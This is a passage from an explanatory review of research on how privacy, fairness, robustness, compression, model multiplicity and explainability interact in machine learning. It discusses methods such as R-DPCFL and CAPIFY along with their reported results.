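| R-DPCFL | 89.3% (90.6%) | 77.2% (78.4%) | 32.8% (36.0%) | 32.2% (33.6%) |
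| True clusters known | 90.3% (91.1%) | 78.4% (78.4%) | 34.5% (37.0%) | 32.9% (33.8%) |

R-DPCFL performed close to the ideal case in which the server knows the true clusters. On MNIST, it raised the minority's accuracy by 25 points over a shared model and nearly closed the gap. Its advantage over clustering by loss alone is less consistent. The researchers write that R-DPCFL did better for the minority in all the MNIST and FMNIST experiments, but in their results, clustering by loss was slightly ahead on FMNIST at ε = 3 and ε = 4. On relabelled CIFAR10 at ε = 2, it led by 21.0% to 18.6%, though both figures varied by about 5 points between seeds.

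Some of the published averages are also inconsistent. For clustering by loss on FMNIST, the average over all clients is 74.4%, higher than the figure for either the minority or the majority. Errors of this size would not change the comparison with a single shared model.

It is less clear how much of the harm came from privacy. Malekmohammadi and colleagues compare each client's accuracy with that of a non-private model trained only for its cluster, and report the largest difference in loss between any two clients. Unlike this benchmark, a shared private model has noise and must handle all four kinds of data. The 2024 comparisons don't include a shared model without privacy, which would separate the effects of these two differences.

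If noise were the main cause, the difference should grow as ε falls. From ε = 10 to ε = 2, it grew from 18.4 to 27.6 points on MNIST, but fell slightly on FMNIST, from 25.1 to 23.0, and stayed at about 9 on rotated CIFAR10. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from no longer training one model on incompatible data. This still helps the minority, but clustering without any DP could give a similar benefit.

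Grouping clients also creates a privacy problem. If the clusters matched gender, a server that grouped clients correctly would learn each client's gender, which PrivFairFL was designed to hide. As in PrivFairFL, the DP guarantee covers only single records, so it does not protect a characteristic that all of a client's records share. In step 4 of the 2024 algorithm, clients add no noise to their choice of cluster. The revision makes that choice private too, but only for single records.

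The method suits cases where each client's data is all of one kind. A hospital that treats both a majority and a minority group still trains one model on all its patients, so clustering the hospitals does not help the minority within each. The 2024 version also requires knowing the number of clusters in advance.

### Protection without clipping

If clipping and fixed noise cause the harm, another form of randomness might avoid it. *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (Malekmohammadi and Farnadi, 2024) studies low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to adapt a language model to new data using little compute. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two much smaller matrices. If A starts random and stays frozen, training has the same effect as multiplying every gradient of W by AᵀA. With the usual scaling, the result is the original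 gradient plus noise that averages to zero and grows as the rank (the number of rows in A) shrinks.

This noise is proportional to the gradient, and the process doesn't clip individual examples. In the batch above, the minority would on average keep its 31% share. That makes LoRA interesting for fairness, but the researchers measured average performance and privacy, not accuracy by group.

They tested it with membership inference attacks on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The attacks' AUC, a success score for which 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.929 with full training to 0.546 with frozen-A LoRA on medical papers, but only from 0.963 to 0.952 on news text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 16.6 to 20.9 on the medical papers and from 27.7 to 37.9 on the news text.

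The formal guarantee does not cover these tests. The theorem requires a quantity Γ to exceed 1, and Γ depends on the smallest eigenvalue of GGᵀ, where G is the sum of all the batch gradients. After T steps with gradients of length at most C, that eigenvalue is at most T²C²/n, where n is the number of rows in W. It follows from the definition of Γ that without added noise, Γ cannot exceed b/(4n), where b is the batch size. GPT-2's matrices have 768 rows, so the batch size would have to exceed 3,072, but the tests used 8 and 16. LoRA made some attacks less successful, but someone who needs a DP guarantee at such batch sizes would still have to add noise.

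### When privacy does not widen the gap

Private data collection can make a model fairer. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, review experiments in which people randomized their recorded sensitive attribute before training. The resulting classifiers were often fairer than those trained on the true attributes and lost little accuracy. Stronger privacy increased the benefit, as did randomizing several attributes instead of one.

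These findings are compatible with the harm from DP-SGD because the two methods add noise to different things. R-DPCFL's clients also use local DP, but add noise to gradients, which obscures what the model could learn from rare examples. Randomizing only the sensitive attribute leaves the other features, the labels and the training process unchanged. It weakens the recorded link between group and outcome, so the model is less likely to use group membership in its predictions.

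Ghoukasian and Asoodeh looked for the randomization mechanism that weakens this link the most. They measure the link as the largest difference in the share of positive labels between any two recorded groups. They give an exact formula for the best mechanism when there are two groups, and a numerical method when there are more. In their tests, the mechanism reduced unfairness more than existing local DP methods did and kept accuracy close to that of non-private models.

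They also prove that a smaller gap in the data leads to a fairer classifier, provided that no available alternative matches that classifier on both accuracy and fairness and beats it on one. Ordinary training does not guarantee that this condition holds. Randomization also leaves proxies in place, such as a job title much more common among women. Earlier theoretical work they review found that randomizing the attribute can worsen unfairness under some conditions, so the benefit depends on the data.

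Even DP-SGD does not always widen the gap between demographic groups. In 2023, Leonard Berrada, Soham De and colleagues at Google DeepMind privately fine-tuned large pretrained image models and came within a few percentage points of the best non-private accuracy. Their private medical classifiers showed no larger gaps than non-private ones.

Pretraining alone cannot explain this, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also started from pretrained models in their face and species tests. The quality of the pretrained model probably matters more. If the model already represents rare cases well, their gradients are small and clipping removes little. The reptile result in the 2019 species test fits this explanation, because the private model classified reptiles well even though they were relatively rare in the training data.

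## Do robustness and explainability belong to the same problem?

Pentyala and colleagues left robustness and explainability out of PrivFairFL. In *Position*, Farnadi, Mohammad Havaei and Negar Rostamzadeh argue against separating the goals like this in foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Data from marginalized communities are scarce, differ from the majority's data, and vary a great deal within each community.
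2. Training mostly rewards a model for fitting the majority, so it learns poor representations of everyone else. (A representation, or embedding, is the list of numbers into which a model turns a text or image before using it for any task.)
3. All later uses of the model draw on these representations, so a poor one causes failures of many kinds, which reinforce each other.
4. Developers should therefore repair the representations during training instead of treating each failure by itself.

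They list eight disparities: in representation, performance, privacy, robustness, hallucination, model understanding, model multiplicity and safety. Representation is the root of the other seven.

Suppose a language model's training text contains little writing in a regional dialect that gives some common words different meanings. The model learns only the majority's meanings, so it misreads dialect speakers' questions. With no general pattern to draw on, it memorizes the few dialect texts it has, which makes it easier for an attacker to tell whose posts were in the training data. The model has learned little that applies to other text in the dialect, so a small change of wording can change its answer, a second model trained with a different random seed may answer differently, and either may invent details. Its answers are also harder to explain, because the real reason for an answer may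 be its resemblance to one memorized post. A safety filter built on the model may also miss slurs against the dialect's speakers.

The membership inference results for small subgroups support the step from scarce data to memorization. The step from poor representations to poor results has weaker support, and the whole chain depends on it. Farnadi, Havaei and Rostamzadeh themselves note that studies conflict on whether bias inside a model predicts bias in its results on particular tasks.

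Scarcity could also cause each failure directly, in which case poor representation would be one more symptom. Testing this would require improving the representations while keeping the data fixed, then checking whether privacy, robustness and explanations improve as well. They should improve together if they have a common root, whereas if there is a trade-off, improving one should make another worse. *Position* reports no experiment, so the evidence has to come from other work, some of it Farnadi's own.

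### Sources and remedies

*Position* attributes flawed representations to both data and training choices. People with poor internet access leave less text behind, and people worried about privacy withhold it. Randomly ordering the training data lets a model forget rare patterns from early in training. Stopping training early can keep it from learning patterns that emerge late, which are often those of small groups. After training, fine-tuning can erase earlier learning, and human feedback brings in the biases of whoever gives it. Prompts leave the parameters unchanged, so they cannot repair a representation.

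The paper ends with four calls to action:

- Group training data by underlying distribution, so that the gradients from different communities conflict less.
- Measure the quality of representations directly, as well as results on tasks.
- Reserve capacity for small groups with mixture-of-experts models, in which a gating network sends each input to specialized sub-networks.
- Use the model's weak spots to decide what data to collect next.

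Like the clustering in R-DPCFL, the first remedy can expose who belongs to which group. The paper also warns that defences against poisoned data can wrongly treat a marginalized community's data as bad, so a robustness tool can harm the people it should protect. Even if the failures share a cause, trying to fix it can involve trade-offs.

### Fairness and robustness

A robust model keeps working when its inputs change, whether through a tiny malicious alteration (an "adversarial example") or a shift in the population. In the tutorial by Farnadi and colleagues, Creager treated some unfairness as a robustness failure, in which a model trained mostly on one population does badly on another. Creager added that this was "not the whole story", since much depends on which task the designers choose and how they define success.

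Robustness research also offers a min-max fairness rule, which minimizes the error of the worst-off group instead of equalizing error rates. Suppose a model errs on 10% of men and 20% of women. An engineer could equalize the rates by making the model err on 20% of men too. Under the min-max rule, a model that errs on 10% of men and 18% of women would be better.

*Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces* (Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2023), with Farnadi as last author, combines fairness and robustness in one definition. It starts from a causal model, which specifies how each feature depends on others plus a personal component. Suppose women in some region earn 40,000 plus a personal component, and men with the same component earn 10,000 more. A man who earns 55,000 has a personal component of 5,000. His "counterfactual twin"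 is a woman with the same component, who earns 45,000. A bank that lends only to people earning over 50,000 accepts him and rejects her.

The definition, which they call CAPI fairness, works as follows:

1. Replace each person's features with their personal components, but keep the sensitive attribute.
2. Measure the distance between people by these components, and count any difference in the sensitive attribute as zero. Twins are then at distance zero.
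3. Require individual fairness by this measure, so that outputs differ no more than people do.

Twins must therefore get the same output, which is called counterfactual fairness. The model must also be robust, because a tiny change to a person's features moves them only a tiny distance. If the bank checks everyone within 1,000 of the man above, it checks men who earn 54,000 to 56,000 and women who earn 44,000 to 46,000, while an ordinary robustness check would cover only the men.

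Their training method, CAPIFY, adds penalties to the usual loss. One penalizes the worst error on any of a person's twins, and the others penalize a loss that changes steeply or unevenly around the person's record. The table shows averages over 100 random seeds on census incomes (Adult), criminal records (COMPAS), a partly synthetic loan dataset and a fully synthetic non-linear dataset.

| Data | Training | Accuracy | Decision differs for a twin | Small alteration changes decision |
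|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary | 80% | 18% | 4% |
| | Adversarial | 80% | 18% | 4% |
| | CAPIFY | 78% | 3% | 5% |
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 68% | 17% | 4% |
| | Adversarial | 68% | 14% | 4% |
| | CAPIFY | 63% | 1% | 4% |
| Loan | Ordinary | 85% | 35% | 23% |
| | Adversarial | 81% | 27% | 16% |
| | CAPIFY | 70% | 22% | 14% |
| Non-linear | Ordinary | 71% | 54% | 41% |
| | Adversarial | 57% | 53% | 37% |
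| | CAPIFY | 45% | 36% | 24% |

On the real data, CAPIFY made decisions much fairer for a loss of 2 to 5 points of accuracy, but there was little fragility to remove. On the loan and non-linear data, fairness and robustness both improved, but accuracy fell sharply. An accuracy of 45% is worse than a coin flip on a yes-or-no decision. A model that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair and robust by this definition, so when both improve with a large loss of accuracy, that is weak evidence that the two problems have a common cause.

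The method also requires a causal model, which a bank would rarely have. Ehyaei and colleagues acknowledge that the trained classifier is not guaranteed to meet their definition. For linear models, they prove that counterfactual fairness requires the sensitive attribute's total effect on the score to be zero. They conclude that such a model must ignore every feature the attribute influences. That conclusion is too strong, because the attribute's effects can cancel out. For example, the bank could subtract 10,000 from men's incomes before applying its cut-off, but it would then be treating men and women differently on purpose, which the law may forbid.

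Rivas and Frank (2026) tested this more directly in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* by training models on the Adult dataset with and without adversarial examples. With ordinary training, a small neural network predicted a high income for men 18.6 percentage points more often than for women, and an attack widened the gap to 24.2 points. With adversarial training, the gap was 18.3 points on unaltered data and 18.9 under attack. Adversarial training therefore prevented most of the increase caused by the attack but barely reduced the unfairness that was already there.

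When Rivas and Frank added a limit on the gap, the gap fell to 10.0 points and the model stayed robust, but balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on high and low earners) fell from 77.5% to 74.3%. The true positive rate went from 8.7 points higher for men to 8.7 points higher for women. These figures are rough because they come from only three seeds. The result is evidence against the general claim that fairness and robustness have a common root. It is weaker evidence against the version in *Position*, because women are not a rare group in Adult and adversarial training is not the repair *Position* recommends.

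### Compression

Developers often prune large models, deleting most of their parameters so they can run on phones. Overall accuracy may hardly change while accuracy for some groups falls a lot. In *Balancing Act*, Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023) measured each group's excess loss, its drop in accuracy minus the overall drop. If overall accuracy falls by 2 points and a group's by 5, the excess is 3. Their method sets a limit on this excess and gives a group more weight in training while its excess is above the limit. Since a batch may contain few members of a small group, the method estimates the group's accuracy from its most recent examples across batches.

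In one test, Hashemizadeh and colleagues deleted 92.5% of the parameters of a network that classified faces by race, and grouped the faces by race and gender. On the training images, the worst-hit group had an excess loss of 30.7 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 2.3 with the limit. On new images the figures were 3.6 and 3.3, which is no real difference. They acknowledge that every method they tried, including their own, fails to reduce such disparities on unseen data.

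The networks classified 93% to 95% of the training images correctly but only about 79% of new ones. Much of the gap that the method closed was therefore probably a difference in memorization. Chang and Shokri found something similar with their fairness constraint. Both results fit the view in *Position* that correcting a model's outputs does not repair what it has learned.

The tests also partly support its warning about early stopping. With 90% of the parameters removed, keeping the version with the best overall accuracy raised that accuracy from 79.6% to 81.0%, but the worst group's excess loss rose from 3.1 to 6.9 points on new images. The excess loss varied a lot between seeds.

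Pruning can nevertheless cause harm itself, even to a group that the full model served well. *Position* also mentions that pruning can make a model more private overall but less accurate for marginalized groups.

### Equally good models that disagree

Two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree about as many as 20% of people. Researchers call this multiplicity, and *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on it. Multiplicity offers perhaps the best hope of making progress on several goals at once. If many models are equally accurate, some may be fairer, simpler or more robust than others, and a developer can look for one of these without giving up accuracy. But a company can use the same search to find a model that passes a fairness test without being fair in other respects.

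Multiplicity also means that a person's result may depend on an arbitrary choice, such as a random seed. Ganesh and colleagues argue that the harm depends on the person's alternatives. It is greater for a defendant, who cannot try another court, than for a job applicant, who can try another employer if one model rejects them. Some variation between employers is useful because it keeps the same people from being rejected everywhere.

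They also write that arbitrariness harms underrepresented groups more, and cite *Position* for the wider pattern of such disparities. *Position* relies on an image-classification study by Ganesh, so the evidence is narrower than the citations suggest.

The number of people affected may be small. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study done with Catalonia's Department of Justice, found that the disputed cases were on average close to the decision boundary. One option in the study is to settle disagreements in the prisoner's favour. This would miss more people who go on to reoffend than other methods would, but far fewer than the current tool does.

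A language model may change its answer to a question when only the format changes. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested this by varying the format of multiple-choice questions, for example by shuffling the options. On a medical benchmark, the accuracy of GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, stayed near 29%, but its answer changed on 52% of the questions, which means it was mostly guessing. Its accuracy was also low on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but its answer changed on only 23% of the questions, so there it was mostly repeating the same errors.

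This complicates the cascade, because *Position* allows for several causes of hallucination but emphasizes uncertainty about sparse data. If a model consistently repeats a myth, the myth may have appeared too often in its training data, in which case the remedy is to filter the data or check the facts. The study compared questions, not demographic groups, so it doesn't show whether marginalized people get more errors of either kind.

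### Fairness and explainability

Explanations can help people judge a model's fairness when no suitable metric exists. In her part of the tutorial by Farnadi and colleagues, Liao described a 2019 experiment by Dodge and colleagues in which people rated the fairness of two models, one fairer than the other. All four types of explanation helped them tell the two apart, and explanations of individual decisions worked slightly better than general ones.

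But explanations can hide unfairness, which researchers call fairwashing. A bank whose model uses gender could publish a simple approximation that uses occupation instead. If the two models agree on nearly every applicant, the explanation looks faithful but conceals the discrimination. Liao also cited evidence that explanations are less accurate for some groups, and that people new to AI gain less from them while feeling more satisfied than they should.

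Unequal accuracy could come from poor representations, as *Position* suggests. But fairwashing is a company's choice, and a novice's misplaced confidence depends on how people read explanations. Better representations would not fix either problem, so explainability fits the common-root argument less well than privacy does.

### The case for trade-offs, and for separate handling

In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality*, Cresswell (2025) also recommends treating the goals together, but on the grounds that they conflict. For each of the ten pairs among fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification (telling users how sure a model is), Cresswell found examples in which pursuing either goal harmed the other. In one study, all six adversarial defences tested made it easier to infer who was in the training data (membership inference), because they increased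 the influence of individual records. Explanations can also reveal membership. Fairness corrections can move people closer to the decision boundary, where a smaller alteration is enough to change the result.

Cresswell looked only for harmful interactions, so the review shows that they are possible everywhere, but not how common or large they are. Most tests suggest that DP-SGD makes models less robust, but one found the opposite. Carefully chosen corrections have also improved fairness and robustness together. Little research covers three or more goals at once. A 2023 review by Ferry and colleagues covered fairness, privacy and explainability, but only in pairs.

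The goals can share a common root and still trade off against one another. Better representations could make every goal easier to achieve, but with representations of any given quality, getting more of one goal still means giving up some of another. The image models that Google DeepMind fine-tuned privately fit this pattern, since strong pretraining greatly reduced the accuracy lost to privacy but did not eliminate the loss.

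Cresswell uses a fictional bank to show the danger of working on each goal separately. One team approves a credit card model as fair, and another then asks for more privacy. The developers retrain the model with DP-SGD, nobody repeats the fairness test, and the new model rejects financially secure women. The auditors in the example recommend teams that work across the goals. Cresswell also advises rerunning every test after each change, a simpler remedy that would let specialists go on working separately.

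Handling the goals separately makes most sense when a law or an application puts one of them first. If a regulator requires a certain level of privacy, a bank can treat that level as fixed and look for the fairest and most accurate model that meets it. The bank doesn't have to decide how much privacy to give up for more fairness, and an outsider can check the privacy requirement separately. Cresswell accepts much of this and recommends ranking the goals before development starts, with patient safety first in healthcare, for example.

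The order can still cause trouble if meeting one requirement removes something needed to meet the next. A hospital that deletes its records of ethnicity to protect patients' privacy can no longer check whether its model works equally well for every ethnic group. It would have to plan for that check before deleting the records, and might instead keep them, for instance, in a form that only a secure computation can use.
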